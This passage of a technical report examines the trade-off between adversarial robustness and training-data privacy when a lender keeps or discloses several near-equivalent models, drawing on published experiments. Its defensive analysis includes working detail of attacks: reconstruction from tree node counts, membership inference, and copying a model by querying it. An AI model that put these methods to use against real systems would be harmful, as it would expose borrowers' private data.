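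Small groups have high reconstruction error and low adversarial accuracy. As the groups grow, accuracy rises and error falls. The curves often have a middle range where robustness has already improved a lot but reconstruction error has not yet dropped sharply. Hsu and colleagues call this a potential "sweet spot" for disclosure. Its position and width vary between datasets, and the researchers leave open what determines this.

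### The slope

To compare datasets, Hsu and colleagues fit a straight line to the points:

adversarial accuracy ≈ β × reconstruction error + constant.

The slope β is about −2 on COMPAS and about −1 on FICO. If adding trees lowers the reconstruction error by five percentage points, the best tree's accuracy under attack rises by about ten points on COMPAS and five on FICO. Hsu and colleagues describe the COMPAS slope as efficient because robustness rises a lot for little loss of privacy. They read the FICO slope as a sign of diminishing returns, with a privacy loss that outweighs the gain in robustness.

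The second reading is too strong. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot show whether returns diminish. At a slope of −1, reconstruction error and adversarial accuracy change by equal amounts in percentage points, but there is no common scale for comparing their importance, and a lender could reasonably care more about either.

The slopes also depend on the units. According to Hsu and colleagues' summary of the datasets, COMPAS has 15 features and FICO has 30, so with 100 records, one percentage point of reconstruction error is 15 table entries on COMPAS and 30 on FICO. The trade-off on COMPAS is twice as favourable as on FICO when measured in percentage points, and four times as favourable when measured per recovered entry.

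### The "privacy-first" rule

Hsu and colleagues propose a rule with two limits for choosing how many trees the lender should disclose, since a slope alone doesn't determine the number. The privacy limit is the largest group whose reconstruction error is still at least 65% of a baseline. The efficiency limit is the knee of the curve, after which giving up more privacy adds much less robustness. Under the rule, the lender uses the smaller of the two limits.

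| Dataset | Privacy limit | Knee | Trees allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| FICO | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 120 | 12 | 12 |

Of the two datasets, COMPAS gains more robustness for each point of privacy lost, but it is allowed the fewest trees because each added tree loses more points. On Diabetes, the privacy limit would allow 120 trees, but the knee of the curve comes at 12, so the rule excludes the other 108, which would add little protection.

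The rule's results depend on its settings, as this invented example shows. Suppose the lender tests five groups of trees and the baseline error is 0.40.

| Trees disclosed | Reconstruction error | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.27 | 62% |
| 12 | 0.23 | 66% |
| 24 | 0.20 | 67% |

The error may fall no lower than 0.26, so the privacy limit is six trees. Hsu and colleagues find the knee with an algorithm called Kneedle. It rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1 and finds the point where the curve is furthest above the straight line between its two ends. Here that point is the group of three trees, so the lender may disclose three.

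Now suppose the lender also tests a group of 100 trees and finds an error of 0.10 and an accuracy of 68%. The new end point changes the rescaling and moves the knee from three trees to six. The lender may then disclose twice as many trees, although it has learned nothing new about the groups of three and six. The knees that Hsu and colleagues report may likewise depend on the largest number of trees they tested. They tested at most 200, although the sets contained thousands, because DRAFT can handle only a few hundred.

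The 35% tolerance matters just as much, since at 15% the lender in the example could disclose only one tree. Hsu and colleagues call their figure "illustrative rather than prescriptive" and expect each organisation to choose its own. They also say there is no universal criterion for picking a point on such a curve.

A more realistic baseline can, perversely, make the rule more permissive. An attacker who knows how common each feature is among borrowers might reach an error of 0.25 without seeing any tree. If that error were the baseline, the rule would allow the error to fall to 0.16, and all five groups in the table would pass.

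Hsu and colleagues write that the privacy limit preserves "plausible deniability", but a limit on average error cannot guarantee this for any individual borrower. If DRAFT reconstructed the records of 35 out of 100 borrowers perfectly and did no better than the baseline on the other 65, the average error would be 65% of the baseline, and the group would still meet the privacy limit.

Averages cause the same problem in membership inference. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, emphasises how many members an attack identifies at a fixed false-alarm rate, because accuracy and AUC can hide leakage that the attacker is confident about. The choice of score can considerably change how much disclosure appears to harm privacy. When Huang and colleagues combined the three UTKFace models, the AUC was only about a sixth higher than for the best single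 model, but at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of members identified more than doubled, from 31.5% to 72.8%.

### The favourable groups on Bank and Diabetes

Hsu and colleagues redrew the curves using evenly spaced trees, the closest trees and the farthest trees. The trade-off appeared with all three choices, but its extent differed, most clearly on COMPAS and Adult. On Bank and Diabetes, some groups of trees combined high robustness with low leakage. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on the diversity of the trees and that these groups deserve further study.

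They describe reconstruction on these two datasets as intrinsically difficult, and this is probably partly because the datasets have so many features. Bank has 48 and Diabetes has 82, compared with 15 for COMPAS. A tree with six leaves has five splits, so it can test at most a third of the features in COMPAS but only about 6% of those in Diabetes. A few such trees leave most of the Diabetes features untested.

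Another reason is the step that pairs rebuilt records with true ones before measuring the error, which *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) also uses. This matching lowers the baseline much more for narrow tables than for wide ones. Suppose a table's only column records whether each of 100 borrowers rents, and 50 do. An attacker who tosses a coin for each row will miss the number of renters by about four on average, so only about 4% of the entries are wrong after matching. With 82 columns, a guessed row rarely resembles any true row closely, so matching helps much less.

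Robustness on Bank may be high partly because only about 12% of the customers in the full dataset accepted the bank's offer. A model that predicts refusal for everyone is right about 88% of the time whatever an attacker changes, and it reveals almost nothing about individual customers. A near-optimal tree that uses very few features would come close to this, so it would be robust and private but of little use to a bank that wants to know whom to call.

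A lender that hopes to find a favourable group also needs to recognise it in advance. Hsu and colleagues identified theirs after measuring both scores, when they already knew the attack.

### What the axes build in

The curve slopes downward largely because of how the two axes are defined. Adding a tree to a group without removing any cannot make the group's best member worse. A larger evenly spaced group does not always contain every tree in a smaller one, since a group of four might consist of the trees ranked 1, 334, 667 and 1,000, leaving out the 500th, which a group of three might include. Small reversals are therefore possible, but larger groups are still more likely to include a resistant tree. If one tree in ten resists the attack, a random group of seven includes one about half the time, and a group of 22 about 90% of the time.

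Adding trees also cannot reduce what an ideal attacker learns, because the reasoning behind Huang and colleagues' first theorem applies equally to reconstruction. Real attacks can deviate from this pattern. Hsu and colleagues plotted similar curves for small neural networks, using the error of a membership attack as the privacy score. Choosing between just two networks greatly improved robustness on the Seeds dataset, but the attack's error did not always fall as the groups of networks grew.

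Adding trees therefore moves both scores in the expected direction, even if the trees that resist the attack are not the ones that leak. This makes a sloping curve weak evidence for Hsu and colleagues' explanation that the same differences between models block attacks and expose the data. Their finding that the farthest trees leak more than an equal number of the closest ones supports it better. The curves do show how much privacy is lost for a given gain in robustness. Adding trees could have barely improved robustness, for example if all the trees shared one weakness, or barely increased leakage, for example if each new tree repeated what the first had revealed.

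The curve also measures privacy against an attacker who has every tree in the group, but robustness against one who has studied only the best tree. An attacker with all the trees could look for changes that fool several at once, and in Hsu and colleagues' tests these joint attacks did more damage on average. A lender that discloses a whole group should therefore expect less robustness than the curve shows.

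The score also gives the defender an unrealistic advantage, because it assumes the defender knows which tree survives the attack. Taking the highest of many measured scores also exaggerates the best tree's accuracy. For example, if 200 trees each have a true accuracy of 50% on altered records and the lender tests them on 100 such records, their scores would have a standard deviation of about five points. If the scores varied independently, the highest would be about 64%. Similar trees tend to score alike, which reduces the exaggeration. The lender can avoid the exaggeration by choosing the replacement tree on one batch of altered records and measuring its accuracy on another.

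### One hundred records and one flipped feature

Because the samples are small, it is uncertain whether all the trees in a set are really good models. Hsu and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.02, so a tree of the same size as the best one can misclassify up to two more of the 100 records and still be included. Chance can produce a larger difference than that. If two equally good trees disagree on ten records, their measured error rates will typically differ by about three percentage points. Some trees in the set may therefore be noticeably worse than the best one on new applicants, and some good trees may be missing. For the sets computed from the full datasets, Hsu and colleagues plotted ordinary accuracy on separate validation records, and the trees stayed close to the best one.

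With more records, each tree would probably reveal less about each borrower. The limit on what a tree's structure can reveal depends on its leaves and features, not on the number of people in the table, so a larger table spreads the same information over more borrowers. The node counts become only slightly more informative. The real trade-off would therefore be more favourable than the curves suggest, at least for small trees. More records may not help with random forests trained without bootstrap sampling, from which Ferry and colleagues could recover the complete training data.

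Hsu and colleagues limited the attack to one flipped feature because DRAFT requires yes-or-no data. Some of these flips are impossible. If a table records separately whether income is above 20,000 and whether it is above 40,000, flipping only the first can produce an applicant who earns more than 40,000 but less than 20,000. Real applicants can also change several things at once. An attack with more flips could affect more of the reserve trees, which would lower the robustness scores without changing the privacy scores. Each slope therefore applies only to attacks that flip one feature.

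### Measurements that hold more fixed

A better test of the trade-off would compare groups of the same size. The lender could assemble many groups of five trees that differ only in how much their members disagree. Accuracy would be similar across groups, and the individual trees would be about equally leaky and equally fragile. The same attacker, with access to the same trees, would then try both to fool the replacement and to rebuild the data. If the more robust groups still leaked more, the number of trees could not be the reason.

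Recent experiments meet some of these conditions. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of CelebA models, they fixed the dataset, the architecture and the number of models. The models still varied in accuracy and individual leakage, and they acknowledge that both affect the result. The distances between the models' internal representations were similar, from 0.061 to 0.093, and they did not test whether the more different pairs were harder to attack with adversarial examples.

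Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured robustness and privacy in single face-recognition networks, so the relationship they found cannot come from the number of models. An attacker with white-box access and an image generator tries to produce a recognisable face for each person in the training data, and leakage is the share of these faces that a separate network identifies as the right person. Robustness is accuracy under the strongest of four attacks on the input. Across 18 models, including undefended networks and networks with three kinds of privacy defence, those that leaked less were less robust. A regression of leakage on robustness, controlling for ordinary accuracy, explained about 95% of the variation in leakage.

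Their exchange rate depended heavily on the size of the attack. The table gives the loss of robust accuracy that corresponds to a one-point drop in leakage, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Largest change to a pixel | Loss of robust accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.31 | 0.24–0.45 |
| 0.0005 | 5.4 | 2.9–58.3 |
| 0.00001 | 0.91 | 0.60–1.93 |

At the usual limit of about 0.031, every model's robust accuracy was zero. Each rate in the table is also calculated with accuracy at the other two attack sizes held constant, although in practice accuracy at all three sizes changes together. For example, one defence cut a network's leakage from 88.2% to 19.0%, while its accuracy under changes of up to 0.0005 fell from 89.9% to zero. The network therefore lost 1.3 points of accuracy per point of leakage removed, much less than 5.4. If Hsu and colleagues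 had tested attacks of several sizes, their slopes might have varied just as widely.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, a later paper by the same team, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) kept the models fixed and changed only the method of measurement. They gave the attack a different loss function and a learning rate ten times higher, which raised the share of faces identified on one defended network from 10.5% to 69.2%. They also re-evaluated the faces produced by the original attack, using a second network trained to resist adversarial examples. On the same images, measured leakage rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one robust model and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for an undefended one. Smith and colleagues don't treat either evaluation network's results as the truth.

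These choices also affected how closely leakage followed robustness. Smith and colleagues fitted the relationship on a few kinds of model and used it to predict leakage in others. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.60 with the standard attack and judge, and 0.74 with the stronger attacks and the robust judge. Some of the improvement may come from the robust judge, which gave robust models higher scores and so would have strengthened the relationship even if the stronger attacks had recovered nothing more.

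DRAFT is also only one attack, and a stronger one could make Hsu and colleagues' slopes look more favourable even though the data would be less safe. Suppose disclosing more trees raises the best accuracy under attack by 40 points and lowers DRAFT's error from 0.30 to 0.10, for a slope of −2. If a stronger attack had an error of 0.20 with few trees and 0.08 with many, the borrowers would be more exposed at both ends of the curve, but the slope would be −3.3, which is more efficient by Hsu and colleagues' standard.

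## Would a single robust model avoid the trade-off?

The lender could try to avoid the trade-off by training one model that is hard to fool and exposing no others. The standard method is adversarial training, which attacks the model at every training step and fits it to the altered records. Instead of the average loss on the records themselves, it minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ η of loss(x + δ, y).

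The model therefore has to predict correctly for each record x and for every input within a distance η of it. If a past borrower with four open credit cards repaid, the model should also predict repayment for an otherwise identical borrower with three or five.

Training enforces stable predictions only around the borrowers in the training data. Predictions for a new applicant are equally stable only if the model generalises well. If it doesn't, an outsider can use the difference in stability to recognise training records.

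### Membership leakage from adversarial training

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Song, Shokri and Mittal measured the leak in networks trained with six defences. They tested their attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. One attack guesses "member" if the network's confidence in the correct answer is above a threshold. Another alters the record to fool the network, then applies the threshold. The table shows the better of the two attacks for ordinary training and for standard adversarial training.

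| Data | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | Ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| | Adversarial | 96.7% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Smartphone motion sensors | Ordinary | 96.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% |
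| | Adversarial | 92.5% | 73.8% | 60.1% |

The motion data, with 561 numerical features per record, most resembles a lender's table. Leakage increased least on this dataset, but the attacker's advantage over guessing still almost doubled. These figures slightly overstate the attacker's success because Song and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the records they tested.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network withstood attacks on 96.1% of its training images but only 46.6% of new ones. An attacker who guessed that an image was in the training set whenever the network withstood an attack on it would be right about 75% of the time, nearly as often as with the tuned threshold. This network was also almost eight points less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one. At a typical tolerance of 1–3%, it would therefore not belong to the Rashomon set.

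Three further experiments support the explanation that the leak comes from fitting the neighbourhood of each record. When Song and colleagues applied adversarial training to only half of the CIFAR-10 training images, membership inference was 67.2% accurate, and with three quarters it was 72.2% accurate. Shrinking the neighbourhood to a quarter of its size lowered this accuracy from 75.7% to 66.5%. When they retrained networks without certain images, the networks' confidence in those images changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training.

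A single model can be made more robust without leaking more about its training data. Song and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that keeps the network's outputs for altered images close to those for ordinary ones. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack rose to 78.7% and membership inference fell to 51.5%. This network was far more robust than the undefended one and leaked less, though its accuracy on ordinary images was about five points lower. On Yale Face, the same penalty reduced the leak only to 63.1%, still above the undefended network's 55.9%. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

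### Newer evidence on single models

Membership attacks have changed since 2019. In *LeakBoost*, Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) use white-box access to construct an image that reveals hidden signs of membership, then pass it to an existing attack. This raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, so a network that looks safe under a confidence threshold may still leak membership. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that a leading attack loses much of its advantage when developers use standard methods against overfitting, without any loss of accuracy. The attack's positive predictions also become much less reliable when members are rare. Neither set of figures compares adversarial with ordinary training, so the size of the privacy gap between them under current attacks is uncertain.

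Robustness may also leak private information to an attacker who has none of the training samples. *Towards trustworthy machine learning in high stakes decision making*, a thesis from Lund University, reports that in personalised models, the internal representations produced by robustness can encode patterns specific to a patient. An attacker can use these patterns to infer that the patient was in the training data.

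Torp and colleagues found that face-recognition networks that leaked less were also less robust. They then ran the most direct recent test of whether robustness affects reconstruction, by reversing adversarial training. They altered a photograph of one person just enough for the network to identify it as another person, then trained the network to give that wrong answer. This teaches the network to rely on faint patterns that carry information but mean nothing to a human viewer. They trained ten networks and randomly chose five for this treatment, which reduced the share of reconstructed faces that a separate network could identify from 84% to 6.5%.

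Making a network more fragile can therefore protect the faces it learned, but other defences reduce robustness less. One defence, which obstructs the attacker's search, cut the identification rate from 88.2% to 16.0%, while accuracy under pixel changes of up to 0.0005 fell only from 89.9% to 76.9%. Such a defence may fail against an attacker with a better search method.

A model that resists reconstruction can still be vulnerable to membership inference. Torp and colleagues also trained a network on faces with shuffled names. It memorized 99.6% of the training labels and got almost every new image wrong, so anyone who knew the shuffled labels could have identified nearly all the members. Yet the reconstruction attack failed, because the network had not learned what any particular person looks like. A lender would have to test a robust model against both kinds of attack.

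### Privacy noise during training

The lender could instead train one model under differential privacy. The usual algorithm for neural networks, DP-SGD, computes a separate adjustment to the network for each record at every training step. It shrinks any adjustment larger than a set limit and adds random noise to the total, so that no borrower has much influence on the finished network.

Training a network with differential privacy can make it easier to fool. In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, using a privacy budget below 5. Private training lowered ordinary accuracy by only 2.6 points, but it lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack from 80.4% to 60.9%. The private network was also less accurate on images altered in ways that no attacker had designed. On foggy images, its accuracy was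 27.0%, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network.

The damage depends on the settings. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used an attack that needs only the network's answers. It fooled one ordinary network on 19.1% of images and a private version on 21.6%. When they loosened the limit on each record's adjustment tenfold, which also increases the noise tenfold, the figure rose to 86.9%. (A later survey, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), cites a similar rise from this paper, from 19% to 95%, as one in membership inference, but it concerns adversarial examples.)

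Some private networks had seemed unusually robust in earlier work. Boenisch and colleagues found that many of the gradients in such networks were zero, so gradient-based attacks had no direction to follow. An attack that doesn't use gradients fooled two of these networks on more than 90% of images. The researchers also found that adversarial examples transferred better between private networks than from ordinary networks to private ones. If a lender trained all its reserve models with DP-SGD, one adversarial example might therefore fool more of them.

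Xu and Chen (2026) argue in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* that noise makes the network learn patterns unrelated to the classes and enlarges its weights, so a small change to the input has a larger effect on the output. They prove an upper limit on the loss under attack that rises with the amount of noise. This does not prove that the loss itself must rise, but in their simulations it did for some groups of data.

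*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) argues that privacy does not have to weaken robustness. Bu and Zhang trained CIFAR-10 models at several learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and attacked them with pixel changes of up to 2/255.

| Training | Learning rate chosen for | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
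| Private, budget of 2 | Accuracy | 92.7% | 27.0% |
| Private, budget of 2 | Robustness | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| Not private | Accuracy | 94.6% | 55.9% |
| Not private | Robustness | 94.3% | 79.6% |

Privacy appears to halve robustness when both models are tuned for accuracy. If they are tuned for robustness instead, the private model is slightly more robust, although it loses almost five points of ordinary accuracy. The attack uses gradients for 20 steps, so given Boenisch and colleagues' results, it would be useful to check these findings with an attack that doesn't use gradients.

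Bu and Zhang's theory covers only a linear model in which training adjusts nothing but the cut-off. In that model, the gain in robustness comes from limiting how much each record can move the cut-off, not from the added noise. Hard cases then move the cut-off no further than easy ones, which can leave it in a more robust position. This shift protects one class at the expense of the other, as when a lender becomes stricter with everyone.

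They also recommend pre-training on public data, which leaves less to learn from the private records. Xu and Chen warn that this works only if the two datasets are similar. When they rotated the private images by 67.5 degrees, a pre-trained network's accuracy fell from 91% to 37%. A lender might likewise gain little from pre-training on public data about borrowers in a different country.

Combining DP-SGD with adversarial training is also difficult. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* points out that adversarial training creates several altered copies of each record. The developer must account for the privacy budget each copy uses, and training takes much more computation.

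### Noise on the input

Differential privacy can make a prediction provably robust if the operator applies it to the input instead of the training data. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced this idea in a method called PixelDP, which treats the pixels of a single image like the records in a database and adds noise inside the network. Differential privacy then limits how far the average score for each answer can move when an attacker changes a few pixels.

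Suppose the lender adds enough noise to give a budget of 0.5 for a change to any one feature of an application. Such a change can raise an average score by at most a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If an applicant's score for repayment is 0.20, an attacker can raise it to at most 0.33, so the lender knows without trying any attacks that the model will still predict default. If the score is 0.35, the limit is 0.58, so the lender has no guarantee that the prediction will stay the same.

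This noise protects the decision about the applicant but not the records of past borrowers. The network's weights can still fit those records closely, and anyone who inspects the weights can look for signs of this. Song and colleagues tested a PixelDP network on CIFAR-10 and found that membership inference was 64.4% accurate, compared with 55.9% for an ordinary network. Noise during training, by contrast, limits how much one past borrower can change the model, but not how much one altered feature can change the model's answer.

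An operator can use both kinds of noise. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) aims to guarantee both privacy and robustness for one network. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with the training data and then alters the input. It uses differential privacy to prove limits on the combined effect of these changes, but notes that such guarantees may reduce accuracy or require more computation.

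### Corrupted records and private statistics

Robustness and privacy support each other when robustness means resistance to false training records. A robust statistic limits how much one record can change the result, so making the statistic private requires less noise. According to *Perturbed M-Estimation* (2021), Dwork and Lei first explored this link in 2009.

If one of 1,001 borrowers falsely reports an income of 100 million, the mean income rises by about 100,000, so hiding any single borrower's effect on the mean would take a very large amount of noise. The median moves by at most one place in the ranking of incomes.

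*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (2022) turns this into a general method. It gives each possible answer θ a score S(θ), which is roughly the number of records someone would have to change before a robust estimator returned that answer. It then draws an answer at random, with probability proportional to

e^(−ε S(θ)).

Suppose the median income is 40,000 and an income of 42,000 is 50 places higher in the ranking. Someone would have to change 50 records to make 42,000 the median, so its score is 50. With ε = 0.1, the method is e^(−5), or about 0.7%, as likely to return 42,000 as the true median. Changing one borrower's record moves every score by at most 1, so no answer becomes much more or less likely. The full method first checks that the data is close enough to what the estimator expects, and returns nothing if it is not.

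The conversion also works from privacy to robustness, as the title of *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) indicates. With a privacy budget of ε, changing k records multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(kε). Suppose a private estimate with a budget of 0.1 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being badly wrong on clean data. With 50 false records, that chance is at most 1.5%. With 100, the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee.

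Both properties require that a few records have little influence. However, these results do not cover changes made after training, such as the loan broker's changes to applications in this report's example. They are therefore compatible with the finding that DP-SGD can make networks easier to fool.

### Several data holders

Even resistance to false records can conflict with privacy when no one is trusted to see all the data. Suppose ten banks train a model together, and each sends a coordinator a summary of its loans. Nine honest banks send values between 0.19 and 0.21, and a dishonest one sends 0.30. The coordinator can easily spot the false value. But if every bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to protect its borrowers, 0.30 no longer stands out, and the dishonest bank can bias the result. In the median example, by contrast, one trusted party sees the true records and adds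 randomness only at the end.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that privacy, robustness and accuracy conflict in distributed learning. Part of the proof considers two possible groups of honest participants. The algorithm cannot determine which group is honest, so its error must be acceptable for both. The larger of the two errors is at least their average, which gives a minimum error for any algorithm that is both private and robust.

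*The Cost of Trust in Machine Learning* (Allouah, 2025), an EPFL thesis, likewise finds that privacy mechanisms can hinder robustness, but also that robust training can help with unlearning, which means removing a person's data from a trained model at their request. Unlearning reduces accuracy much less than differential privacy does. If a lender used unlearning, it would help a borrower who asks for deletion but would not protect other borrowers.

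### What diversity adds

Robustness and privacy can conflict even in a single network, without any model diversity. Adversarial training can reveal which records were in the training set because a large network can fit the region around each one. Song and colleagues found that larger networks fitted altered training images better and also leaked more. A network too small to do this leaked less but was also less robust.

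Sparse trees have very little capacity, so a single tree is usually fragile but cannot leak much information through its structure. This holds for any training method, including adversarial training. More information can leak through the structure of such trees only if the lender exposes more of them, and this part of the conflict comes from having several models.

The lender might not need adversarial training to find a robust tree. Hsu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Rashomon sets of sparse trees contain individual trees about as robust as those trained for robustness. The lender could deploy one of these and expose no others. It would still need a backup in case the broker found a change outside the limit the lender had tested.

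## Can the alternatives be kept hidden?

A lender can hold many models and show outsiders only one. Hsu and colleagues recommend that organisations keep a diverse Rashomon set internally, for robustness and reproducibility, and limit what they disclose. An organisation that has to disclose something could disclose models only up to the "sweet spot" on its trade-off curve or release a few representative ones.

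The advice to release representative models is in tension with the paper's own experiments, in which a diverse selection of trees leaked more information than an equal number of similar ones. A representative sample would presumably include models that differ widely. Keeping most of the set internal is sounder advice, but its value depends on how the lender uses the hidden models.

### Five levels of exposure

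| Exposure | What the lender gains | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve models stay unused | The option of switching later | Nothing from the reserve, unless someone steals it |
| The lender serves one model at a time | Recovery once it notices an attack | The answers of the current model and of every earlier one |
| The lender serves a vote | Some resistance to attacks that nobody has noticed | The joint answers, and the split of the vote if the lender reports a score |
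| Outsiders can query every model | Outside checks on how much the models disagree | Each model's answers, and so the vote as well |
| The lender publishes every model | Full inspection and reproducible results | Each model's structure, and any record counts stored in it |

An unused reserve stays private only while it is secure. If the lender stores it alongside the deployed model, a single intruder can steal both. If that intruder is also the attacker, the theft is as bad as publishing the reserve.

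Publishing the models never leaks less than allowing queries to all of them, because someone who holds the models can answer any query without the lender. Allowing queries to every model never leaks less than releasing only their majority vote, because someone who can query them all can work out the vote. A vote is harder to compare with serving one model at a time. Three models can give eight combinations of answers about one applicant, and a majority vote shows only whether at least two of them predict default. If the lender serves the same three models in turn, someone who submits the same application each time learns the whole combination. Over a short period, however, a single model may leak less than a vote. Rezaei and colleagues found that the averaged confidence of several networks often revealed more about membership in the training data than the confidence of one.

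The reason to let outsiders query or download every model has to be accountability. This access does not make the system harder to fool, since attackers can then test a trick on all the models before using it.

### How secrecy wears away

Outsiders keep the answers they have recorded even after a model is withdrawn, so a broker who keeps querying through four switches has the answers of five models. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) points out that an arbitrary choice of model can change the privacy risk of people in the training data, including people who are not currently at risk. A borrower whose presence in the data is not revealed by the first four models may be revealed by the fifth, so the lender should check each reserve model for leaks before serving it.

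Rotating models on a schedule uses up the reserve faster than switching only after an attack, and choosing a model at random for each application uses it up faster still. If the lender draws from ten models, someone who keeps submitting the same application needs about 29 attempts on average to get an answer from all ten. They cannot tell which model gave which answer, but the share of approvals approaches the share of models that approve. That share is the average prediction that Hsu and colleagues use to measure distributional leakage. The lender could prevent this by using a secret, fixed rule to assign each application to a model, so that a repeated application always gets the same answer. An applicant might still get a new assignment by changing an irrelevant detail.

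Outsiders can also copy a model that they can only query. Suppose the lender uses a logistic model, a kind of linear model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability of default p, and reports that probability. The weights w and the constant b satisfy

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · x + b.

Each application x gives the outsider one equation. With 20 features there are 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen applications are enough to solve for them all. For example, if changing one feature from "no" to "yes" raises p from 0.2 to 0.5, the left side rises from −1.39 to 0, so the weight of that feature is 1.39. Rounding the probabilities makes the copy less exact.

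A sparse tree that returns only a decision takes more queries to copy, but the number is still feasible. There are at most about 2.8 × 10¹¹ trees with six leaves and 20 yes-or-no features. A tree that disagrees with the lender's on more than 1% of applicants has less than a 10⁻¹³ chance of matching it on 3,000 applicants drawn at random. Across all possible trees, the chance that any such tree matches is only about 2%. An outsider who finds a six-leaf tree that fits all 3,000 answers can therefore be fairly sure that it agrees with the lender's on at least 99% of applicants. The small number of possible trees limits what one tree can reveal about past borrowers, but it also makes the tree easy to copy.

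Few brokers could submit 3,000 loan applications, though an online tool that gives instant quotes might make this practical. Limits on queries would slow the copying.

An attacker with a good copy of the model can search for weaknesses almost as if they had white-box access. But the lender's answers don't include the number of training records at each node, so the copy lacks these counts, which the reconstruction attack DRAFT needs. Secrecy may therefore protect the borrowers' records for longer than it protects the model against manipulated applications.

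### Signs of which component answered

Records of how a system reached its answer can leak information too. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in mixture-of-experts language models, where a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many small networks called experts. The experts are components of one model, not alternative models that could each do the whole task. Operators may log the router's choices for debugging, load analysis or safety audits, and outsiders sometimes gain access to these logs.

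Tan and colleagues fine-tuned three such models on text from arXiv, GitHub and Wikipedia, then tried to identify which texts the models had been fine-tuned on. Their attacker uses shadow models fine-tuned on similar texts and combines many signals from the model's output with the average share of routing each expert receives.

In all nine combinations of model and text, adding the router data raised the share of members identified at a 1% false-alarm rate, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. The largest gain was from 67.3% to 76.6%. The attacker did not need the router's exact probabilities, since a record of which experts it chose added 2.8 to 10.4 points. These attacks were already strong without the router data, so the gains don't measure what that data would reveal alone.

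The leak did not depend on the router memorising anything. When Tan and colleagues kept the router fixed during fine-tuning, its logs still added 9.0 points on the arXiv texts, compared with 8.4 when they trained it as well. Fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representations of the texts, and the router's choices reflected those changes. Adding noise to the logs reduced the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6, but it also lowered their correlation with the true logs to 0.59, which made them less useful to the operator.

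These figures do not apply to a set of separate trees, but the lender has a similar weakness. If each decision letter shows a version number, or if one model responds noticeably faster than another, an outsider can sort the answers by model and copy each model separately.

### Returning only the decision

The lender can withhold probabilities and return only "approved" or "refused". This blocks the equation-solving attack on linear models and hides how confident a model is about a past borrower, but it does not stop membership inference.

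Huang and colleagues used the UTKFace photographs to test this restriction against PRIME, their attack on models trained for different tasks. Like Rezaei and colleagues' sampling attack, this version of PRIME measures how steady each model's answers are. The attacker sends each model 30 noisy copies of a photograph and records how often the answer is correct and how often it changes.

| Models attacked, with labels only | AUC |
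|---|---|
| Gender | 0.565 |
| Race | 0.602 |
| Age | 0.694 |
| Average of the three | 0.620 |
| All three together | 0.775 |

Huang and colleagues report a 24.9% improvement over the average, but the improvement over the age model, which an attacker could have used alone, is 11.7%. PRIME's AUC on this dataset was higher with full outputs, at 0.925, so hiding the probabilities seems to help. But the models' reported accuracies also differ between the two tests, so the drop in AUC does not isolate the effect of hiding them.

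The attack takes about 90 queries per person, a pattern a lender could look for. It may also work better on photographs than on loan applications, because the smallest possible change to a yes-or-no feature reverses it. Returning only the majority decision would give the attacker less information than returning each model's answer. The sampling attack also often became weaker against ensembles.

### Ensembles designed to hide something

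Operators can also use several models to protect the training data. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (2021) presents a method called SELENA, which starts by training several models on different parts of the data. When someone submits a record from the training data, the response comes only from models that were not trained on it. Suppose the lender trains five models and leaves a different fifth of the borrowers out of each. For any past borrower, exactly one model was trained without their record, and it processes that record as it would a new applicant's.

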